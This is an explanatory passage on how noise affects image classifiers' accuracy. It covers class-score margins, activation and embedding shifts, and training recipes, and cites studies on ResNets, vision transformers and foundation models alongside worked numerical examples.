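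Wang and colleagues tested whether attention is responsible for transformers' lower error on corrupted images. With the same training recipe, a small transformer called DeiT-S had an error of 42.8% on ImageNet-C, compared with 51.2% for a ResNet-50. They then gave convolutional networks three features of transformers: patches at the input, wider filters in the later layers, and fewer activation and normalization layers. The best of these networks had an error of 42.3%, slightly below the transformer's, without using attention.

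So at least on this average over 15 corruptions, a convolutional network does not need attention to match a transformer. Two of the three changes widen the area that a filter covers, which should also help against noise. Removing activation functions might help for a different reason, because each ReLU can give noise a positive offset. Keeping only one of the three ReLUs in each block, at the best position, lowered the error by 0.6 to 2.4 points in three designs and raised it by 0.4 in the fourth. Keeping the wrong one raised it by up to 17 points. Clean accuracy also rose in the three designs that improved, so the gain may have little to do with rectified noise.

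## Accuracy tests on noisy images: when an activation shift changes the predicted class

A classifier can still be correct after large shifts in its hidden layers, as long as the correct class keeps the highest score. Noise causes an error only if the resulting shift in the class scores eliminates the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Accuracy under noise therefore depends on both the size of the margins and the size of the shifts.

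### How a shift uses up the margin

Let a be the activations that enter the output layer and v_j the weights for class j. If y is the correct class and j is a rival, a shift Δa changes the gap between their scores by

(v_y − v_j) · Δa.

The rival class outscores the correct class if this change is negative and larger in size than the gap. Suppose v_y − v_j is (3, 4) and the gap is 2. The shift (0.4, −0.3) changes the gap by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The shift (−0.3, −0.4) has the same length, 0.5, but it changes the gap by −0.9 − 1.6 = −2.5 and causes an error. No shift shorter than 2/5 = 0.4 can cause an error, because (3, 4) has length 5.

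Random noise changes the margin by a different amount each time. If the margin is 2 and the change is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the classifier makes an error when the margin falls by more than two standard deviations, which happens in 2.3% of cases. If the noise also lowers the margin by 1 on average, the margin only has to fall one standard deviation further, and errors occur in 15.9% of cases.

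| Effect of the noise on a margin of 2 | Mean noisy margin | Standard deviation | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Scatter of 1, plus independent scatter of 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 7.9% |
| Scatter of 1, plus a systematic fall of 1 | 1 | 1 | 15.9% |
| Scatter of 2 | 2 | 2 | 15.9% |

In this example, a systematic fall of 1 in the margin causes as many errors as doubling the random scatter. Independent sources of scatter add up more slowly than systematic shifts because their variances add, not their standard deviations. The positive offset from ReLU and outdated batch-normalization statistics can therefore matter even when they are small compared with the random part of the shift. Their direction also matters, since an offset that raises the margin by 1 would cut the error rate to 0.1%.

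When the average margin is negative, more scatter can reduce errors. With a mean margin of −1, the network misclassifies 84% of cases if the standard deviation is 1, but 69% if it is 2.

The average margin over a test set is a poor predictor of accuracy, because most errors occur on images with small margins. If every image has a margin of 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 causes errors in 2.3% of cases. If half the images have a margin of 0.5 and half have 3.5, the average is still 2, but the same noise causes errors in 15.4% of cases.

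### Predicting errors from the clean image

The scatter can be estimated without running any noisy copies. Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, approximated the variance of a class score under weak Gaussian noise by

σ²‖g‖²,

where g lists the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixel values. This is the one-layer formula with derivatives in place of weights. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find derivatives, gives all of g.

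The same formula works for the gap between two scores. If the gap is 2 and its gradient has length 20, noise with σ = 0.05 gives the gap a standard deviation of 1, which leads to the 2.3% above. The formula leaves out any systematic change in the scores because Rodner and colleagues assume that the average noisy score equals the clean one.

A score that is high on the clean image can still be unstable under noise. In photographs of birds, Rodner and colleagues found that the scores that changed most under very weak noise (a standard deviation of one 8-bit step) were high on the clean image. The photographs with these scores tended to show low-contrast birds, while those with the most stable scores often showed birds with distinctive colour patterns. However, a high score can fall a long way without changing the predicted class, as long as it remains the highest.

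Clean margins do help to predict errors. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, used 44 classifiers and images that a camera had photographed again from a screen or a print. They took the images that each classifier had labelled correctly in the original version and looked for the ones it got wrong after recapture. The table shows the share of these failures among the 20% of images ranked as most at risk, under mild recapture conditions:

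| Ranking | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 20% | 20% |
| Smallest clean margin, in probabilities | 57.7% | 35.7% |
| Lowest average probability of the correct class over 18 corrupted copies | 67.2% | 44.9% |

The corrupted copies improve the prediction because they also show how far the network's output shifts for each image. Two of the 18 copies have Gaussian noise, and the rest have other changes such as fog and blur. Recapturing an image changes its colour, contrast and sharpness as well as adding camera noise, so these results support the general role of margins and shifts, but they don't give a figure for pixel noise alone.

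### Keeping half of the first-stage channels

Yang and colleagues, who found fewer stable channels in the deeper layers of ResNet-18, also tested whether stable channels protect accuracy. The experiment had four steps:

1. For one type of corruption, they averaged the shift of each channel in the first stage over many images and divided it by the pixel change.
2. They ranked the channels and split them into a more stable and a less stable half.
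3. They set one half to zero and kept the other. To give both versions a fair chance, they trained a new linear classifier on the resulting activations, using clean images only.
4. They measured the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on corrupted ones.

The gap was clearly smaller with the stable half, whether the classifier was attached after the first stage, at either of two later points or at the end of the network. This advantage held across all 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C. The later layers had the same weights in both versions, so the difference must come from the channels that entered them.

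The half with the smaller gap can still be less accurate on noisy images. For example, the stable half might score 60% on clean images and 40% on noisy ones, a gap of 20 points, while the other half scores 68% and 43%, a gap of 25 points. This could happen if the stable channels are stable partly because they respond weakly to everything. Removing half the channels also gives the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on, which may lower accuracy more for one half than for the other.

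A training method from the same paper provides a further test. Early in training, it selects the half of a stage's filters whose outputs change least when the images have altered contrast and added noise. It replaces the other filters with rearranged copies of the selected ones and then freezes the whole stage. In ResNet-18, the effect depended on which stage received this treatment:

| Position in the network | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
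|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 32.9 |
| 1 (first stage) | 68.6 | 34.8 |
| 3 | 69.1 | 33.2 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 33.0 |
| 7 | 67.7 | 32.1 |
| 9 (last) | 66.5 | 30.6 |

The gain in the first stage is probably real. Eight further runs with different random seeds scored between 34.2% and 37.6% on corrupted images, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. The gains at positions 3 and 5 are too small to distinguish from chance.

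The decline with depth is harder to interpret. Simple edge and colour filters may be good enough to freeze after a few passes through the data, while later filters need longer training. Freezing the later filters early also lowers clean accuracy, so the table does not show that stability matters less in later layers.

For a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe, the method reduced the error under Gaussian noise from 67.5% to 57.0% of AlexNet's error, but accuracy on clean images fell from 80.7% to 79.5%.

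### Embedding shifts and accuracy

Many current image classifiers are a large pretrained network, often called a foundation model, with a simple classifier on top. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, called the embedding, and the simple classifier compares the embedding with one direction per class. The embedding is therefore the last hidden activation that noise can shift before the classifier computes the class scores.

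*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured these shifts in four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models. DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that Meta trained without labels on 142 million images. The researchers applied nine types of change to the images at five strengths each, including Gaussian noise with σ from 0.02 to 0.10, and scaled every embedding to length 1. Their main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions of an image. If two embeddings lie on opposite sides of a ball with radius 0.1, they are 0.2 apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

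They tested accuracy for two of the six models. Across the nine types of change, the average radius correlated strongly with the average loss of accuracy:

| Model and classifier | ImageNet | Food101 (101 dishes) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, compared with class names | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14, trained linear classifier | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Each correlation rests on only nine points, but the relationship also held between images. Under a given type of change, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. A regression fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half with a small error.

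This is good evidence that, within one model and one set of classes, larger shifts go with more errors. It doesn't show that the model with the smaller radius is more accurate under noise. As in the hidden layers, the shift has to be compared with the distance between images, which can differ between models even when embeddings are scaled to length 1.

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-L/14 further so that JPEG-compressed copies of an image would have the same embedding as the original. When that was the only goal, the average radius fell from 0.084 to 0.01, but accuracy on clean images fell from 68.38% to 0.16%, close to random guessing among 1,000 classes. The network had become stable by making its embeddings useless for telling the classes apart. When training also had to keep the clean embeddings close to their old values, the radius fell only to 0.06 and clean accuracy only to 67.99%.

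The six models also differed in the size of their shifts. Transformers had smaller radii than ResNets of similar size under all nine types of change. Model size alone does not determine stability, since larger CLIP models generally had larger radii than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model had smaller radii than the smaller one.

### How accurate current models are under noise

With mild noise, the best large models now lose very little accuracy on ImageNet. The figures from Liu and colleagues, averaged over σ from 0.02 to 0.10, are:

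| Model | Images | Clean | Gaussian noise | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 68.4 | 66.0 | 2.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | ImageNet | 86.6 | 85.7 | 0.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Food101 | 92.0 | 86.6 | 5.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | Food101 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 4.4 |

Ten years earlier, noise of similar strength caused large drops in accuracy. When Rodner and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.063 to the brightness of each pixel in photographs of flowers, an AlexNet's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 43.6%. In their tests on birds, setting 4% of the pixel values to zero lowered accuracy by about 20 points for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and about 10 for VGG19. The datasets and the exact noise differ, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement since then is large.

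The same network loses more accuracy on Food101 than on ImageNet, even though its clean accuracy is higher on Food101. Noise could cause larger embedding shifts for pictures of food, or the margins between food classes could be smaller. The accuracy results alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers, ranging from AlexNet to a version of DINOv3 with 6.7 billion parameters and including recent image-text models such as SigLIP 2. When images that a classifier had labelled correctly were corrupted, it mislabelled 6.45% of them at severity 2 and 13.71% at severity 4. These are averages over all the models and nine types of corruption, of which only Gaussian noise is pixel noise. The task was also easier than usual because the classifiers chose among 200 classes instead of 1,000.

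Even good models lose a lot of accuracy under strong noise. The ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, for example, lost 13 points in Kim and colleagues' tests.

### The training recipe against the design

Yang and colleagues report results for several networks trained with both a standard recipe and a modern one. The modern recipe uses 600 passes through the data instead of 90, alters the training images more strongly and mixes pairs of images, but it does not add Gaussian noise to the pixels. The last column is the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better).

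| Network | Recipe | Clean accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Standard | 71.4 | 86.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | Modern | 72.1 | 86.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Modern | 80.7 | 66.5 |
| ResNet-101 | Standard | 77.0 | 70.4 |
| ConvNeXt-base | Modern | 84.0 | 53.6 |

The new recipe lowers ResNet-50's error by 10.2 points, while doubling the number of layers lowers it by 6.3. The recipe also lowers ResNet-50's error scores on the three noise corruptions from between 80 and 83 to about 68. But the design still matters. ConvNeXt-base, a larger and newer convolutional network, has an error 12.9 points lower than that of ResNet-50 with the new recipe.

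The training recipe barely helps MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. The recipe's effect depends on the network, so no single number can describe how much training matters compared with design. Part of ResNet-50's gain reflects its higher accuracy on clean images.

### A small share of noisy training images

Adding noise to the training images is a more direct approach. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the share of noisy training images from 0% to 100%. They used Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 and, in separate experiments, impulse noise and blur. They repeated every setting ten times and tested the networks on clean images and on a test set in which every image was corrupted.

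Adding Gaussian noise to just 5% of the training images (2,250 of 45,000) greatly reduced the loss on noisy test images. With impulse noise, most of the improvement came between 0% and 10%, and larger shares added little. The loss on clean images tended to rise with the share of noisy training images and the strength of the noise, and stayed lowest at σ = 0.1.

Loss and accuracy can change by very different amounts. The usual loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If p rises from 0.0001 to 0.4, the loss falls from 9.2 to 0.9, but the prediction is still wrong if another class has 0.6. Part of the fall in loss could therefore come from images that are still misclassified, but with less confidence. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues report that 10% noisy images also improved accuracy on corrupted test images, with little effect on performance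 on clean images.

The benefit probably comes mainly from the weights rather than from better batch-normalization statistics. In the earlier example, noise raised a channel's variance from 1 to 1.5. If 10% of the training images are noisy, the stored variance becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05, well below the 1.5 of a noisy test image. The network must have learned filters that pass on less noise, larger margins for noisy images, or both. Measuring activation shifts and margins at each share of noisy training images would show which.

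Rodner and colleagues set a random 10% of the input values in every training image to zero throughout training. This greatly improved accuracy on noisy bird photographs but lowered it on clean ones. They recommend this method only if the images in actual use are much noisier than the training images.

### Heavily corrupted training images and the centroid rule

When the training images are almost pure noise, the differences between network designs largely disappear. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* derives that very wide fully connected networks trained on such images assign a test image to the class whose average training image, or centroid, it matches most closely.

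The main experiments replaced each pixel of a training image, with probability p, by a random value between 0 and 1, and kept the labels correct. At p = 0.8, people can hardly recognize anything in the training images, but a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units still classified about 70% or more of clean test images correctly on three datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and Japanese characters.

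Averaging makes this possible. Suppose a pixel is 0.3 brighter on average in pictures of one digit than in those of another. If noise replaces 90% of the pixel values, the difference shrinks to 0.03. But over 6,000 images per class, the random error of the average is only about 0.004, so the difference is still easy to detect.

The derivation uses a theory in which training a very wide network amounts to comparing the test image with every training image. The comparison depends on their overlap, the average product of corresponding pixel values. For noise pixels the overlap averages to zero, and for the surviving pixels it is proportional to the clean overlap. Adding up the overlaps with all the images of class i gives a score of approximately

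constant + A · √(N/(Kd)) · ξ_i + B · (1 − p)(N/K) · x · (m_i − m)/d,

where N is the number of training images, K the number of classes, d the number of pixels, x the test image, m_i the centroid of class i and m the average of all training images. The term with ξ_i, a standard normal random number, comes from noise that does not average out.

The signal, measured as the last term divided by the random one, grows in proportion to (1 − p)√(Nd/K), so four times as many training images can make up for halving the number of surviving pixels.

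The activation function and depth affect only the constants A and B, which are the same for every class. They therefore cannot change which centroid matches best, although A and B can change how strongly the random term interferes. This result applies only to fully connected networks trained with heavy corruption, so it does not show that the activation function never matters under noise. The ResNet-50 comparisons of ReLU, SiLU and GELU, by contrast, used networks trained on clean images.

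The centroid rule is linear, so zero-mean pixel noise in the test images scatters the margins but does not lower them on average. This removes the systematic part of the shift, but it requires a very simple classifier. The rule works for centred digits, whose class averages still look like digits, but it would probably work much less well for photographs, where a cat can be anywhere in the picture.

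Networks trained with moderate corruption do better than this limit. In tests on digits with noise in both the training and test images, *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* found the highest accuracy when the two sets were about equally corrupted. Every network was still most accurate on clean test images, unlike many of Eckstein and Srinivasan's networks, which did best with noise present.

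### What an accuracy score leaves open

When noise is added, the loss of accuracy is the share of images that become misclassified minus the share that become correctly classified. Wei and colleagues measure the two shares separately by comparing the predictions for each image before and after the change. Many predictions can change with little effect on accuracy. In a test by Rodner and colleagues, flipping the bird photographs from left to right changed AlexNet's prediction for 14.05% of them, but accuracy stayed at 62.56%.

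The error rate also depends only on the ratio of margin to shift. A network with a margin of 2 and a scatter of 1 makes as many errors as one with a margin of 20 and a scatter of 10, although the second network's shift is ten times as large. The error rate doesn't distinguish scatter from a systematic change either, since two rows of the first table both give 15.9%. Running many noisy copies of the same image would separate the two, because the average of the copies' scores shows the systematic change and their spread shows the scatter.

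More careful statistics on the output cannot show which layer a problem starts in. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) calculate an upper bound on the network's average squared error that holds with 95% probability at a given noise level. They treat the network as a black box, so the method works for any design but gives no information about the hidden layers.

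Accuracy tests on existing models also cannot separate the effect of the design from that of the training recipe. Wei and colleagues note that their collection of 44 classifiers does not isolate the effect of architecture, since the models also differ in training data, size and resolution. Training two designs with one shared recipe is better, but the result may hold only for that recipe. ResNet-50's corruption error is 9.5 points lower than MobileNetV2's with the standard recipe and 19.6 points lower with the modern one. A fair comparison would train every design with every recipe, repeat each combination several times, and record the margins and activation shifts along with the accuracy.
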